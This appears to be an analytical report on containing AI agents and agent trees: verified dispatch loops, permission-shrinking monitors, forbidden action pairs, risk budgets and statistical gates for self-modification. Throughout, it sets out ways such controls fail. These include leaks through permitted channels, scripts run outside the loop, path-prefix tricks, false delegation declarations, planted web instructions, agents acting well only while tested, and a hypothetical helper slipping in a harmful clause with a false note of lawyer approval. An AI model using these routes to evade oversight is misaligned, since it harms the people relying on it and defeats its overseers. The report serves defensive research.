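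The network's maker may also be hostile. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a network can hide behaviour in it that no efficient inspection will find. For some learning methods, this is true even if the inspector sees all the weights. Requiring proofs before accepting a network avoids this problem, but it would mean rejecting almost every network that anyone now wants to use.

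### Estimating failures too rare to see

If nobody can prove that a network never fails, the next best option might be to estimate how often it fails. Ordinary testing is too slow for very rare failures, because ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion with 95% confidence would take about three billion runs without a failure. Yet a network with that failure rate has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a billion uses. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also warns that large-scale use can make improbable events certain to happen eventually.

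Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs. Suppose a network misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain code word, which appears in one prompt in a million. A tester who knew the word could put it in half the test prompts and count each failure as two millionths of a failure. The average would be about one in a million after a few dozen runs. In practice, the tester doesn't know the word, so a program has to search for inputs that cause failures. The 2026 paper reports that for the rarest outputs, the search often finds nothing and the estimate falls to zero.

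Other methods estimate the probability of a failure without finding an input that causes it. They fit a probability distribution to the network's internal activations and use it to estimate how often extreme values would cause the failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) tested these methods on small language models with eight kinds of text and found them less accurate on average than methods that search for inputs. The 2026 paper found that they mainly overestimate the probability of rare events, because activations contain outliers and dependencies that the fitted distribution misses. For a creator deciding whether to start a child, overestimating the probability of failure is safer than estimating it as zero.

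The same paper describes breaking a rare event into stages that a tester can measure separately. If a run must pass six stages to fail, and one in ten of the runs that reach each stage passes it, the probability of failure is one in a million. This method requires a score that rises as the network gets closer to failing. The score may not rise if the failure is triggered by a hidden code word, because a prompt with one letter wrong can look completely normal.

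Heuristic arguments, which Paul Christiano and others have worked on, are a compromise between estimates and proofs. Like a proof, a heuristic argument is based on the network's structure, not on a sample of runs. But it treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection, while a proof allows for the worst case wherever something is unexplained. For the hundred small errors, a heuristic argument would give a typical total of around 1 or less, while a proof would guarantee a limit of 10.

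This could allow useful conclusions about networks that are far too large for compact proofs. However, a new fact can overturn such a conclusion, which can't happen to the conclusion of a valid proof whose assumptions are true. Treating errors as unrelated may be reasonable when they are accidents of training. It is much riskier when the network comes from an untrusted creator, which could have arranged for all hundred errors to point the same way on one chosen input.

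## Verifying the software through which agents act

A language model only produces text, and ordinary software turns some of that text into actions, such as sending an email or changing a file. Engineers may be able to prove that this software never takes certain actions even if they can prove almost nothing about the model, as long as the proof holds for any text the model produces.

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, did this for PocketFlow, a framework for building agents that is 100 lines long according to its documentation. They compare their approach to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity if the active controls fail for any reason. In PocketFlow, a developer divides a task into nodes, such as "read the landlord's email" and "revise the draft", and joins them with labelled arrows. When a node finishes, it returns a label, and a dispatch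 loop follows the arrow with that label to the next node.

### Allowing for every possible request

The verified loop accepts the model's requests only in a few fixed forms, called typed actions. Moon and Varshney's interface has four. A simpler one for the helper in the lease example might have two:

write(path, text)

stop

A typed action is only a request, which the company may forbid. For example, a request to overwrite the company's accounts is a valid action of the form write(path, text). The software's response is a boundary event. The software either writes the text to the file or refuses, in which case nothing happens outside the framework.

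The proof replaces the language model with a procedure that has no code. The only assumption about this procedure is that it returns some typed action, so the proof must cover every such action at every step, including the forbidden ones. Verification researchers call this "havoc". The proof therefore doesn't depend on the model's training, intelligence or motives.

### Two machines and a proof that they match

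Moon and Varshney verified three rules: the agent reads only files in its workspace folder, calls only tools on an approved list, and takes no more than a fixed number of steps. The method works the same way for "no write outside the project folder", a simpler example that they didn't verify.

A policy is a condition

Π(s, a, e, s′)

on the state s before a step, the action a, the event e and the state s′ afterwards. Here Π requires that if e writes to a file, the file is in the project folder.

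The proof uses two descriptions of the software. One, the concrete machine, describes how the loop works. Its state might include the current node, the number of steps taken and an ordered log of the files written. Given write(path, text), the machine checks the path and the step count. If both are acceptable, it writes the text and adds the path to the log. Otherwise, it refuses.

The abstract machine describes only what matters for safety. Its state is the set of files written so far. Whatever the action, it can do one of two things:

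- write to a file in the project folder and add the file to the set
- do nothing

Every step of the abstract machine clearly obeys Π. The remaining task is to prove that the concrete machine refines it, meaning that everything the concrete machine does corresponds to something the abstract one could do. Two states match if the files in the concrete log are exactly those in the abstract set. Two events match if both write to the same file or both do nothing. Refinement then has three conditions:

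- the machines start in matching states
- if their states match and the concrete machine takes a step, the abstract machine can take a step with the same action and a matching event, after which their states match again
- if the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the matching concrete step

Suppose a programmer adds a feature that saves a backup of every draft to a temporary folder before the loop checks the path. The concrete machine now writes outside the project folder. The abstract machine has no such step, so the proof fails and the verifier reports the problem.

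The soundness theorem follows by induction. Take any sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. The machines start in matching states. If they match before action aᵢ, the abstract machine has a matching step for that action, and they match again afterwards. Every run of the concrete machine therefore has a run of the abstract machine beside it, with the same actions. All the abstract steps obey the policy, so all the concrete ones do too:

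for every sequence of actions and every i: Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁)

The abstract machine saves little effort for a loop this short. In a large framework, the concrete machine could be thousands of lines long, while the abstract one might still fit on a page that people can read and debate.

### A proof written by language models

Moon and Varshney wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. As *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) explains, a Dafny programmer states what must be true before and after each procedure and supplies invariants for the loops, and an automatic theorem prover checks them. Dafny then compiles the verified program to Python. The guarantee applies to this compiled loop, so a company that installs only the original framework doesn't get it.

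Language models did most of the work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the framework's code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications and proofs and repaired those that failed. A model with access to the code could write a specification that merely describes what the code does, and the verifier would then accept a trivial proof. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney had the model write the safety condition without access to the code, using only the interface and a template listing the kinds of property to prove.

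Each specification also had to pass three checks before the final verification:

- it must be valid Dafny, which the system has to confirm within 30 seconds
- if the system guts the invariant and empties the proofs, verification must fail
- if a language model introduces a plausible mistake into the proof file, verification must fail

Moon and Varshney tried this on two workflows, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. They ran each with and without the restriction on seeing the code. Every part passed the three checks and the final verification, which took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per part. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, and runs in which the model could see the code used 25% to 56% more.

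One of the four runs nevertheless produced an empty guarantee. The document workflow keeps a list of the documents it has read, but the template only had a place for a list of tool calls. The model that could see the code noticed the mismatch and left the list of tool calls empty. "Every tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no tool calls, and the proof didn't restrict the agent's reading at all. The model that couldn't see the code used the list of tool calls for documents, so its proof did restrict which documents the agent read.

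None of the three checks detected the empty guarantee because they test whether the proof as a whole can fail, not whether each safety condition applies to anything. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each list can acquire entries. Until someone adds that check, a person has to read what the theorem states about each kind of action.

### Created agents that share the interface

Since the proof covers every sequence of actions, it also covers many agents that nobody has examined. (Applying it to created agents is this report's own inference.)

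Suppose the model simulates the landlord's negotiator, who in turn imagines what a lawyer would advise. Whatever these simulacra want, they can change the company's files only through actions requested in the model's output, and the proof covers all of those actions. It therefore doesn't require anyone to count the simulacra or find their goals in the model's activations.

The proof also covers child agents that can act only through the same loop. If ten of them send requests to one loop that handles them one at a time, the loop receives a single sequence of actions. The theorem holds for every sequence, so the child agents can run any code and conspire freely. This depends on the loop handling requests one at a time. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which proves results about defences against instructions planted in what an agent reads, explicitly requires software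 that issues calls in parallel to present them to the monitor in some order. PocketFlow can run nodes in parallel, but Moon and Varshney's theorem doesn't cover concurrency.

If each helper has its own copy of the loop, the folder rule still holds for the whole group, but the limit on steps doesn't. If each copy allows 100 steps, ten helpers can take 1,000 steps in total unless they share a counter.

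The theorem doesn't cover a child that starts outside the dispatch loop. Suppose the helper saves a script in the project folder, which the rule permits, and a scheduled job on the company's server runs every script it finds there. The script's actions are not events of that loop. An approved tool that can start programs leaves a similar gap, because the policy checks only that the tool is on the list, not what the programs it starts do.

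To close this gap, starting an agent has to be a typed action that the policy restricts. Let S(a) mean that all of a's effects pass through a verified loop that enforces Π. Suppose the loop starts a child only in an environment where S will be true of it, and there is no other way to start one. Then every child of an agent with property S also has S, so by induction, if the first agent has S, all its descendants do too.

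The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise, because the loop never relies on a child's reasoning. A single proof about the loop covers every new program, whereas proof-carrying code requires a separate proof for each. However, the loop can't take a child's code into account, so it has to block every forbidden action, even when the child's code guarantees that the action would be harmless.

### Whether every effect passes through the loop

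Moon and Varshney assume that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified loop. They call this condition effect exclusivity, and security engineers have long called a similar condition complete mediation. PocketFlow doesn't provide it automatically. According to its documentation, the framework has no built-in tools, so developers write their own, and a function that opens a file directly bypasses the loop's checks. Moon and Varshney say their theorem doesn't cover direct Python calls. Their claim that only their method has conditions with a formal proof is therefore too generous, because the machine-checked part is the refinement, and effect exclusivity remains an assumption about each installation.

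A company can do a good deal to make the assumption true. *Proof of Execution* (2026) shows that the record of an agent's actions is complete if only the component that carries them out holds the necessary credentials. For example, if only the loop has the password to the company's email account, a child running elsewhere can't send email from that account, although it could still open its own. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, mediation is established when the agent's software checks and executes every call itself, and giving the agent an unmonitored browser breaks the assumption. A proof that depends on isolation also needs evidence that the isolation exists. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*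 (2026).

The assumption can also be true but of little use when the interface is too broad. Many agents that write software can run any command in a shell, a program for controlling a computer through text. If "run this command" is a typed action, the loop would have to determine what the command will do, and by Rice's theorem no method can do that for every command. Moon and Varshney accept that their guarantee fails with a general shell, and recommend narrow interfaces.

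A narrow interface keeps agents from doing much of what people want them to do. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) instead lets agents use the shell and observes what each command does. The system, developed largely at Google DeepMind, runs the command on a disposable copy of the files and holds back its network requests. It infers simple actions, such as "copy" and "upload", from the operations it observes, and makes the changes real only if a policy allows them.

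The policy labels files, and the labels carry over when information moves from one file to another. If the helper copies the company's accounts into a harmless-looking draft, the draft inherits the label "sensitive" and the helper can no longer upload it. Because the policy language is part of Lean, its users can prove that a policy has a given property over runs of any length.

The system can't track exactly how information moves inside a program, so if a program reads one file and later writes another, the second file inherits the first one's label even if the program copied nothing. As a result, the system blocks some harmless work. On two collections of programming tasks, it stopped every attack that it could trace and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. The attack result excludes attacks through things the system can't trace in detail, such as database queries, and attacks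 that break no rule about files or networks. The theorems about the policy assume that the system infers the actions correctly, which Sistla and colleagues tested but did not prove.

### Whether the policy forbids the right things

Even a rule as simple as the folder rule can go wrong. Moon and Varshney's theorem states that the path of every file the agent reads passes a test called StartsWith, which compares it with the path of the workspace. Suppose the test compares plain text and the workspace is

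/projects/lease

The path /projects/lease-accounts/rent.txt starts with the same characters as the workspace's path, so it passes, although it belongs to a different folder. Adding a slash to the end of the workspace's path fixes this case. The designer also has to convert each path to a standard form before the test, because /projects/lease/../accounts would still pass, although the two dots mean "go up one folder". A folder inside the workspace may also be a link to a folder outside it, which comparing text can't reveal. The proof would be valid in all these cases, but it would only cover the text of the paths, not the folders they lead to.

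Rules with limits are harder still. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, describe an agent with two permissions, which the software tries in order:

1. delete B once
2. delete A once

The agent can delete A and then B. Now suppose someone extends the first permission to cover either A or B, which seems only to give the agent more freedom. Deleting A now uses up the first permission, so the agent can no longer complete the legitimate task of deleting A and then B. It can also delete A twice, which is forbidden.

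Shivakumar and colleagues built a policy language whose checks can certify that a revised policy still allows every task the old policy allowed. In a test set the researchers wrote themselves, the checks certified all 21 revisions that did so and none of the 30 that didn't. A certified revision can still be unsafe. Doubling the number of emails an agent may send preserves every existing task, but it also lets the agent send a second copy of a report that should go out only once.

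None of these systems can enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that their guarantees hold only if the supplied policy is correct, and that nobody can directly check a policy against ordinary-language instructions, which may be ambiguous. For example, "Keep the lease work in the lease folder" might or might not permit a reminder in the office calendar.

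### The layers below the loop

Moon and Varshney's proof does not cover Python, the operating system or the processor that the verified loop runs on. It also assumes that the Dafny verifier and compiler are correct, as well as the small piece of code that converts the model's text into typed actions. Moon and Varshney tested the compiled Python with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This test would catch a gross compilation error but not a rare one.

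They recommend running the framework inside a sandbox as well, so that an agent that finds a fault in the loop or in Python still has another barrier to cross. Sandboxes have faults too. Moon and Varshney cite a flaw in the Linux kernel, disclosed in April 2026, that had gone unnoticed for nearly ten years and let programs gain permissions they shouldn't have. Tether depends on even more unverified software, including the operating system's kernel and the code that observes commands and intercepts network requests.

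Moon and Varshney stress that their guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, which already accounts for every possible action, but less true of the whole system. A more capable model doesn't create new faults in the kernel or the policy, but it is more likely to find existing ones. People can repair such faults one by one, though, and each repair works equally well against weak and strong models. Nobody knows how to repair a bad motive in a trained network with the same confidence.

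### Harm in permitted text

The policy can refer to the form of an action, the inputs to that action and the state of the system, but not to whether a sentence is true or an argument is honest. Moon and Varshney therefore exclude deception and manipulation from their method, and suggest combining it with statistical methods that estimate how often a model produces bad text.

The helper could save a draft lease in the right folder, within its step limit, with a clause on page 30 that lets the landlord double the rent. It could also write a covering note assuring the company that the lawyers had approved the clause. Saving both files would obey the folder rule. The loop could enforce a stricter policy that requires a lawyer's approval before the draft leaves the company, but the protection would then depend on the lawyer noticing the clause.

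## Limiting permissions and total risk in a tree of agents

The verified loop applies one policy to every agent that acts through it, but the lease agents need different permissions. The helper must read the correspondence and email the landlord, while the rent collector only needs to visit some websites. If the rent collector inherits all the helper's permissions, a web page with planted instructions could get it to email the company's accounts to a stranger.

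### Permissions that can only shrink

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, describe a monitor that runs outside the language model and keeps a grant for each agent. A grant states

- the purpose of the agent's task
- the labels of the data it may move, such as "confidential"
- the operations it may perform
- the destinations to which it may send data
- how many further generations it may create

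A child's grant may include only labels, operations and destinations from its creator's grant. The child's purpose must fall within the creator's, and the child must be allowed fewer further generations than its creator. An agent allowed no further generations can't delegate. The monitor checks every action that moves data against the grant of the agent requesting it. By the induction over descendants, every such action stays within what a user granted to the first agent.

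The monitor also refuses an action if anyone has revoked the grant held by one of the agent's ancestors. Suppose the company calls off the negotiation while the predictor still has an email to the landlord in its queue. DelegateGuard blocks the email, whereas a fixed list of approved destinations would let it through because the landlord is still on the list.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the monitor on 45 attacks in five kinds of office work. Two small open models followed the planted instructions in 42 and 44 of the cases, and the monitor blocked all the resulting actions. They acknowledge that this mainly confirms that the code works as intended, since every attack involved something the agent had no permission to do. In a harder test, agents exchanged messages over several turns and could try again after a refusal. The monitor reduced the number of runs with a leak from 38 out of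 45 to 9. All nine leaks went through comments on a code repository, which the agents had permission to write and outsiders could read.

### Leaks through a permitted channel

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a large class of monitors can't prevent leaks like these. Such a monitor bases its decisions on who is acting, for what purpose, with which labels, operation and destination, and under which chain of grants, but ignores the message's content and length. Suppose it permits some harmless message to a destination that an outsider can read. If an agent replaces the harmless text with a secret and changes nothing else, the monitor has the same information, so it permits that message too, and the outsider can read the secret.

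They state this for any secret, which is too strong if the monitor tracks labels reliably. Suppose the predictor is allowed to send the landlord data labelled "offer", and the company's maximum rent is labelled "private". If the predictor can't remove that label, the monitor can tell the two messages apart and block the second. In the tests, however, the agents declared their own labels and could leave one out. Reliable labels also don't help when the secret has a permitted label, as it would if the company had filed its maximum rent with its offers.

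A monitor that searched messages for the secret text stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks, because those tasks involved sending the same information to someone entitled to it. Another option is to limit the amount of information passed, for example by having software accept only a ten-bit number from the predictor.

The monitor's protection also depends on the first grant, which trusted software outside the model derives from the user's task. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside address to this grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, even though the monitor enforced the grant correctly.

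### Combinations of permitted actions

Shrinking each agent's permissions doesn't stop two agents from combining theirs, as when one reads the company's accounts and another emails what the first learned. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) therefore adds a list of forbidden combinations to each agent's permissions. A child agent receives only resources, types of action and classes of data that its creator has, but it inherits all of its creator's prohibitions and may receive more.

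A gateway outside the model records the types of action that agents have taken during a session and checks each new request against a list of forbidden pairs. If the list forbids combining "read accounts" with "send email outside the company", the gateway refuses whichever is requested second. Muruaga proves that this prevents every forbidden outcome, provided that each outcome requires a pair of actions on the list and the gateway handles requests one at a time. The proof is short because the first action of a pair is already in the record when the second is requested.

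He tested this by inserting the attacker's request directly into the agent's run, so the results didn't depend on whether a model would have followed the request on its own. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. Without the gateway, attempts to steal data succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of task. With it, none succeeded. The gateway also reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of attacks that manipulated records such as calendars or payments from 90.5% to 12.1%.

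In another set of tests, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data when it had the full list, but 39.9% succeeded after he removed a single pair. Even with the full list, 60.4% of the attacks that needed only one harmful action got through. The gateway also starts a new record for each session, so it doesn't stop an agent from reading the accounts in one session and emailing them in the next. In separate tests on ordinary tasks, the share that agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve blocked actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

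Muruaga also gives each agent a damage allowance. Every resource has a score for how much harm its misuse could do, and an agent may use a resource only if the score fits within what remains of its allowance. He proves that a child can never use a resource that its creator could not. The proof requires that the amount its creator has already used count against the child's allowance from the start.

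This theorem covers one line of descent at a time. If ten children each count only their own use, together they can use ten times their creator's remaining allowance. To limit the whole tree, the children have to share one counter, or the creator has to divide its remaining allowance among them.

### Depth limits and declarations of retained work

The falling number in a DelegateGuard grant guarantees that every chain of delegation ends, but it doesn't limit the total number of agents. The chain ends because a whole number can't keep falling without reaching 0. If every agent has ten children, a limit of three generations still allows 1,110 descendants. With no limit on children, one agent could keep creating them forever.

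A fixed depth limit can also hinder legitimate work. In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) describe Volt, a coding agent that has no such limit. They worried that an agent would hand its entire task to a child, which would hand it to another child, and the work would never get done. Before a sub-agent can create another sub-agent, it must therefore state which part of the work it is delegating and which part it will do itself. If it can't name any work it is keeping, the software refuses the request and tells it to do the task directly.

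Ehrlich and Blackman claim that this rule guarantees termination because each delegation strictly reduces the work. They saw no runaway delegation in their evaluation. The rule is probably useful because it makes a model consider whether it needs a sub-agent, but it doesn't prove that delegation ends.

One difficulty is that the software relies on the agent's own description of what it is delegating. The helper could write "I am delegating the rent comparison and will check the result", then give its child the whole lease project. A second child could make the same declaration to a third. Each statement sounds reasonable, but the statements contain no quantity that must shrink with each delegation.

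Even honest declarations wouldn't guarantee that delegation ends. An agent could do half of its task and delegate the other half, and its child could do the same. The remaining work would be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always shrinking but never reaching zero. As with loops, a proof of termination needs a quantity that must run out after finitely many steps. Tasks can also grow, as when a child checking one clause finds that it refers to three contracts.

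The rule exempts the first agent, read-only agents that can't create others, and agents that split their work into parallel tasks. The last exemption matters most. Volt has a tool that starts a full agent for every item in a list, and those agents can use the same tool. Ehrlich and Blackman report that this hasn't caused endless recursion, "likely because" each level works on something smaller. But they describe nothing that would stop an agent from putting its entire task in a one-item list.

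A fixed budget of computing time can guarantee a limit on the number of descendants. Suppose the first agent has 1,000 units, creating a child uses one unit, and any time given to the child is subtracted from its creator's. Then there can never be more than 1,000 descendants. The proof doesn't depend on the agents' descriptions of their work or of what they are keeping.

### Charging for risk when an agent acts

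Limiting the number of agents isn't quite what the company wants either, because a hundred agents that draft leases in a sandbox can do less damage than one that can sign them. In *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, Wang (2026) therefore treats creating an agent and giving it authority as separate decisions. She calls her method Progressive Risk Vesting.

Every new agent starts in a sandbox that prevents a specified kind of harm, such as revealing the company's accounts. Inside it, the agent may think, write drafts and create more sandboxed agents, which uses computing time but adds no risk. When an agent asks to do something that could cause the harm, such as emailing the company's landlord, a governor outside the tree decides whether to allow it. The governor refuses if the request's risk is more than what remains in a risk budget shared by the whole tree. If it approves the request, it subtracts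 that risk from the budget.

Let δ be the budget and let Hᵢ be the event that the i-th approved action causes the harm. The governor charges an amount aᵢ, which has to satisfy two conditions:

P(Hᵢ | everything known before approval i) ≤ aᵢ

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … ≤ δ, in every possible run

The method guarantees that the probability of any harm, anywhere in the tree, is at most δ. The proof uses the union bound, which is the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their probabilities. For the first n approvals,

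P(H₁ or H₂ or … or Hₙ) ≤ P(H₁) + P(H₂) + … + P(Hₙ)

The first condition implies that P(Hᵢ) is at most the average of aᵢ over everything that might have happened before approval i. The right-hand side is therefore at most the average of a₁ + … + aₙ. The second condition ensures that this sum never exceeds δ, so its average doesn't either. The bound holds for every n, so it also holds if the approvals never stop.

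The proof holds for any depth and number of agents, and it doesn't assume that the agents fail independently. If a thousand agents each have a one in a thousand chance of causing harm, their bounds add up to 1. With a budget of 1%, the governor would approve only ten of them and keep the other 990 in the sandbox.

A creator can transfer part of its budget to a child, which reduces its own balance by the same amount. Because no balance is copied, the children together can't spend more than their creator had. This rule allows the budget to be divided among several children, which Muruaga's theorem leaves open because it covers single chains.

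Wang compares her method, which charges for actions, with one that charges for every agent when it is created. In a simulation, an agent generates several candidate solutions and acts on the one with the best score. The budget is 5% and each charge is 1%, so charging at creation allows at most five candidates. Charging for the action allows any number, and fourteen works best. The average result, after subtracting the cost of computing, is about 6% better. But the candidates are random numbers, so the simulation doesn't show how much a company would gain with real agents.

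This way of adding up risk is correct only if the sandbox blocks the harm completely. If reading the accounts is itself harmful, reading them must count toward the total risk. A sandboxed agent can also do harm through the helper that created it, for instance by drafting a misleading email that the helper sends. The theorem covers this case only if the risk assigned to the helper's email takes into account that the sandboxed agent wrote the draft.

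### Why an average risk is the wrong charge

The phrase "everything known before approval" is the most demanding part of the theorem. Suppose half of all draft emails have no risk of revealing the accounts and the other half have a 2% risk. The average risk is 1%, so a monitor that reports 1% for every draft is correct on average.

Suppose the helper sends only the most persuasive drafts, which are the ones that quote the company's figures. Each email it sends then has a 2% risk of a leak, but the governor counts only 1%. With a risk budget of 5%, the governor approves five emails. If the leaks are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%.

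This problem can arise without malice if the helper chooses drafts based on something related to their risk. Wang points out that a tree of agents can repeat such choices at every level. A valid charge must therefore be correct for the selected drafts, given all the information used to select them. Testing a monitor on a random sample of drafts doesn't ensure this.

### When authority multiplies

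Wang also uses a branching process to model what happens without a budget. Each authorised agent generates some candidates, and each candidate gains authority with probability s. Each authorised agent causes harm with probability p. All of these events are independent.

Suppose each authorised agent has exactly two candidate children, and let h be the probability that neither an authorised agent nor any of its descendants ever does harm. The agent itself must be harmless, which has probability 1 − p. Each candidate must either stay in the sandbox, with probability 1 − s, or gain authority and have a harmless line of descendants, with probability sh. So

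h = (1 − p)(1 − s + sh)²

If the equation has two solutions between 0 and 1, the larger is the right one. (To see why, start with a tree of no generations, for which h is 1, and add one generation at a time. The value of h falls and settles at the first solution it reaches.) The total risk is 1 − h:

| Chance that a candidate gains authority | Average number of authorised children | Total risk if p = 0.001 | Total risk if p = 0.00001 |
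|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 89% | 89% |

In the first row, authority dies out quickly, with an average of two authorised agents in the tree, including the first. The total risk is therefore about twice the risk of one agent, and making each agent a hundred times safer reduces the total risk by a factor of a hundred.

In the second row, each authorised agent creates one more authorised agent on average. Most trees are small, but a few become enormous, and these account for most of the risk. The total risk is proportional to the square root of p, so reducing p a hundredfold for each agent reduces the total risk only tenfold.

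In the third row, the improvement makes almost no difference. The tree has an 8/9 chance of growing forever, and if infinitely many agents each have the same small chance of causing harm, one of them eventually will. The total risk therefore stays above 8/9, or about 89%, for any p greater than zero.

In Wang's own calculations, the number of candidates varies at random, and the pattern is the same. With p = 0.005, total risk is 1.2% for an average of 0.6 authorised children, 9.7% for an average of 1, and 51.9% for 1.4.

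A depth limit prevents infinite trees, but the risk may still be large. In the third row of the table with p = 0.001, stopping after five generations of descendants gives a total risk of 2%. Ten generations give 15%, and twenty give 87%. A company that chose its limit by testing small trees could badly misjudge the risk of larger ones.

The total risk depends heavily on the assumption that the agents' risks are independent. Agents that run on the same language model are likely to share its faults. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the model has a fault that makes every agent harmful, and otherwise all the agents are safe. The total risk is then 0.1% in all three rows. But shared faults can also make the total risk worse. If there is a 1% chance of a shared fault that always leads to harm, reducing the agents' separate risks can't bring the total below 1%. Wang describes her risk model as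 a diagnostic and says that her numerical studies, which are all synthetic, don't estimate the safety of real agents. Her budget theorem is more reliable because it doesn't assume independence.

### Risk budgets for agents that rewrite themselves

Statisticians have long used similar budgets for successive tests, and *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies one to self-modification. The original Gödel machine needs a proof that a rewrite is an improvement, but this version needs only statistical evidence and limits the probability of ever accepting a rewrite that isn't an improvement.

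If the total budget is δ, the k-th test may use

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

These amounts add up to δ even if the tests go on forever. With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second about 0.83% and the third about 0.42%.

One of the tests works like a series of bets. The old and new versions attempt the same randomly chosen task, and X is the new version's score minus the old one's. A gambler starts with £1 and bets a fixed fraction λ of their money on the new version each time, so each task multiplies the money by 1 + λX. If the new version is no better, the money doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/αₖ pounds is at most αₖ. The system accepts the new version only if the money reaches that amount, which is £40 on the first test and £120 on the second. By the union bound, the probability of ever accepting a version that isn't an improvement is at most δ.

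Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of a program that repeatedly adjusted a numerical integration method. When the program accepted any change that looked good on eight tasks, 76.5% of the runs included at least one bad change. With the statistical test, no runs included a bad change, but the program needed about nine times as many comparisons. A test that allowed a 5% risk of error for each change, with no limit on the total risk, did equally well with slightly fewer comparisons.

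They also trained an image classifier through two rounds of changes. The system accepted the first change, which raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points over 25,000 comparisons, and rejected the second, which made almost no difference. A revision of the paper no longer counts some earlier learning experiments as certified improvements, because their published bounds didn't support accepting the changes.

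Wu and colleagues subtract from the risk budget for every test, including those that a candidate fails, while Wang subtracts only for approved actions. The difference matters when a creator can keep submitting candidates. Suppose every candidate is harmful, and each has a 1% chance of passing a safety test by luck. After a hundred candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one has passed. A budget that loses 1% per test would run out long before then. If one candidate passes, a governor that ignored the 99 failures and subtracted only 1% would underestimate the risk by a factor of a hundred, since that candidate is certain to be harmful. In Wang's method, the certificate for that candidate has to take the failures into account.

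The two budgets also limit different things. A rewrite that improves an agent's average score can make it more dangerous, for example if it negotiates better rents but reveals the accounts once in ten thousand negotiations. Wu and colleagues state that their result doesn't bound catastrophic losses. The result also requires that the agent can't alter the test, the data or the record of the budget, even when it modifies itself.

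Shrinking budgets make progress harder because later changes need stronger evidence. In one setting, Wu and colleagues calculate that a small but real improvement has a 29% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, but less than a 5% chance at the stricter level allotted to the tenth test. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) addresses this by limiting the expected share of accepted changes that make the agent unacceptably worse. Each accepted change then lets the system be less strict with the next. Across the paper's experiments, an average of 3% of accepted changes were inferior, compared with 46% when the system accepted any change that scored higher on a validation set.

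Limiting the share of accepted changes that are bad is a sensible target if a bad change lowers a benchmark score by a few points, but the wrong one if a bad change does irreversible harm. If 3% of a thousand accepted changes are bad, that is thirty bad changes.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) calculates how severely safety requirements can limit progress. Suppose a gate scores every proposed change, and the scores for safe and unsafe changes form two bell curves one standard deviation apart. If the gate may accept only one in a million unsafe changes, it will accept only about 87 in a million safe ones. A gate that accepts only changes with a valid safety proof avoids this trade-off, because it never accepts an unsafe change and can still accept a good fraction of the safe ones.

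This is a good argument for proofs where they are available, but the figure of 87 assumes that the gate can't collect more evidence. Testing each change for longer would move the two curves apart. Wu and colleagues prove a related result, that a system with a fixed lifetime budget and a suitable limit on the evidence from each test will almost surely stop accepting changes eventually. They add that a system may avoid this by gathering more evidence over time.

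### Who could supply the charges

Wang's theorem takes the charges as given. A company could estimate them from past records for an agent that has done the same job thousands of times. A new kind of agent has no records, and its creator's track record doesn't carry over, because the two may fail in different ways. The creator also can't supply the charge, because it is seeking the approval.

A proof can sometimes justify adding zero to the total risk for a particular action. If a verified loop prevents an agent from writing outside a folder, we don't need to estimate how often the agent would try. That zero depends on the proof's assumptions, however, so the risk of faults in the operating system or the policy would have to be counted separately.

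Where there is no proof, testing can supply a charge under strict conditions. Suppose an agent causes harm with some unknown probability q each time anyone uses it. The governor tests it n times in a realistic sandbox and authorises a single use if nothing goes wrong. The probability that the agent passes and then does harm is

(1 − q)ⁿ × q

This probability is small if q is small, because the agent rarely does harm, and also if q is large, because the agent rarely passes. It is at most about 0.37/n for any q. With 1,000 tests, the governor therefore needs to deduct only 0.037 percentage points per candidate from the total risk limit, so a limit of 1% allows 27 candidates. It must make the deduction before testing, as Wu and colleagues do. Otherwise a creator could submit candidates until one passed by luck, without the failed ones counting against the limit. If an agent will be used a hundred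 times instead of once, the deduction rises to about 3.5 percentage points.

This calculation doesn't require knowing the agent's code, but it assumes that each real use is like another random test. An agent that can recognise a test can behave well until the tests are over. The landlord may also send the real agent something that no test included, especially if he has worked out what kind of agent it is.

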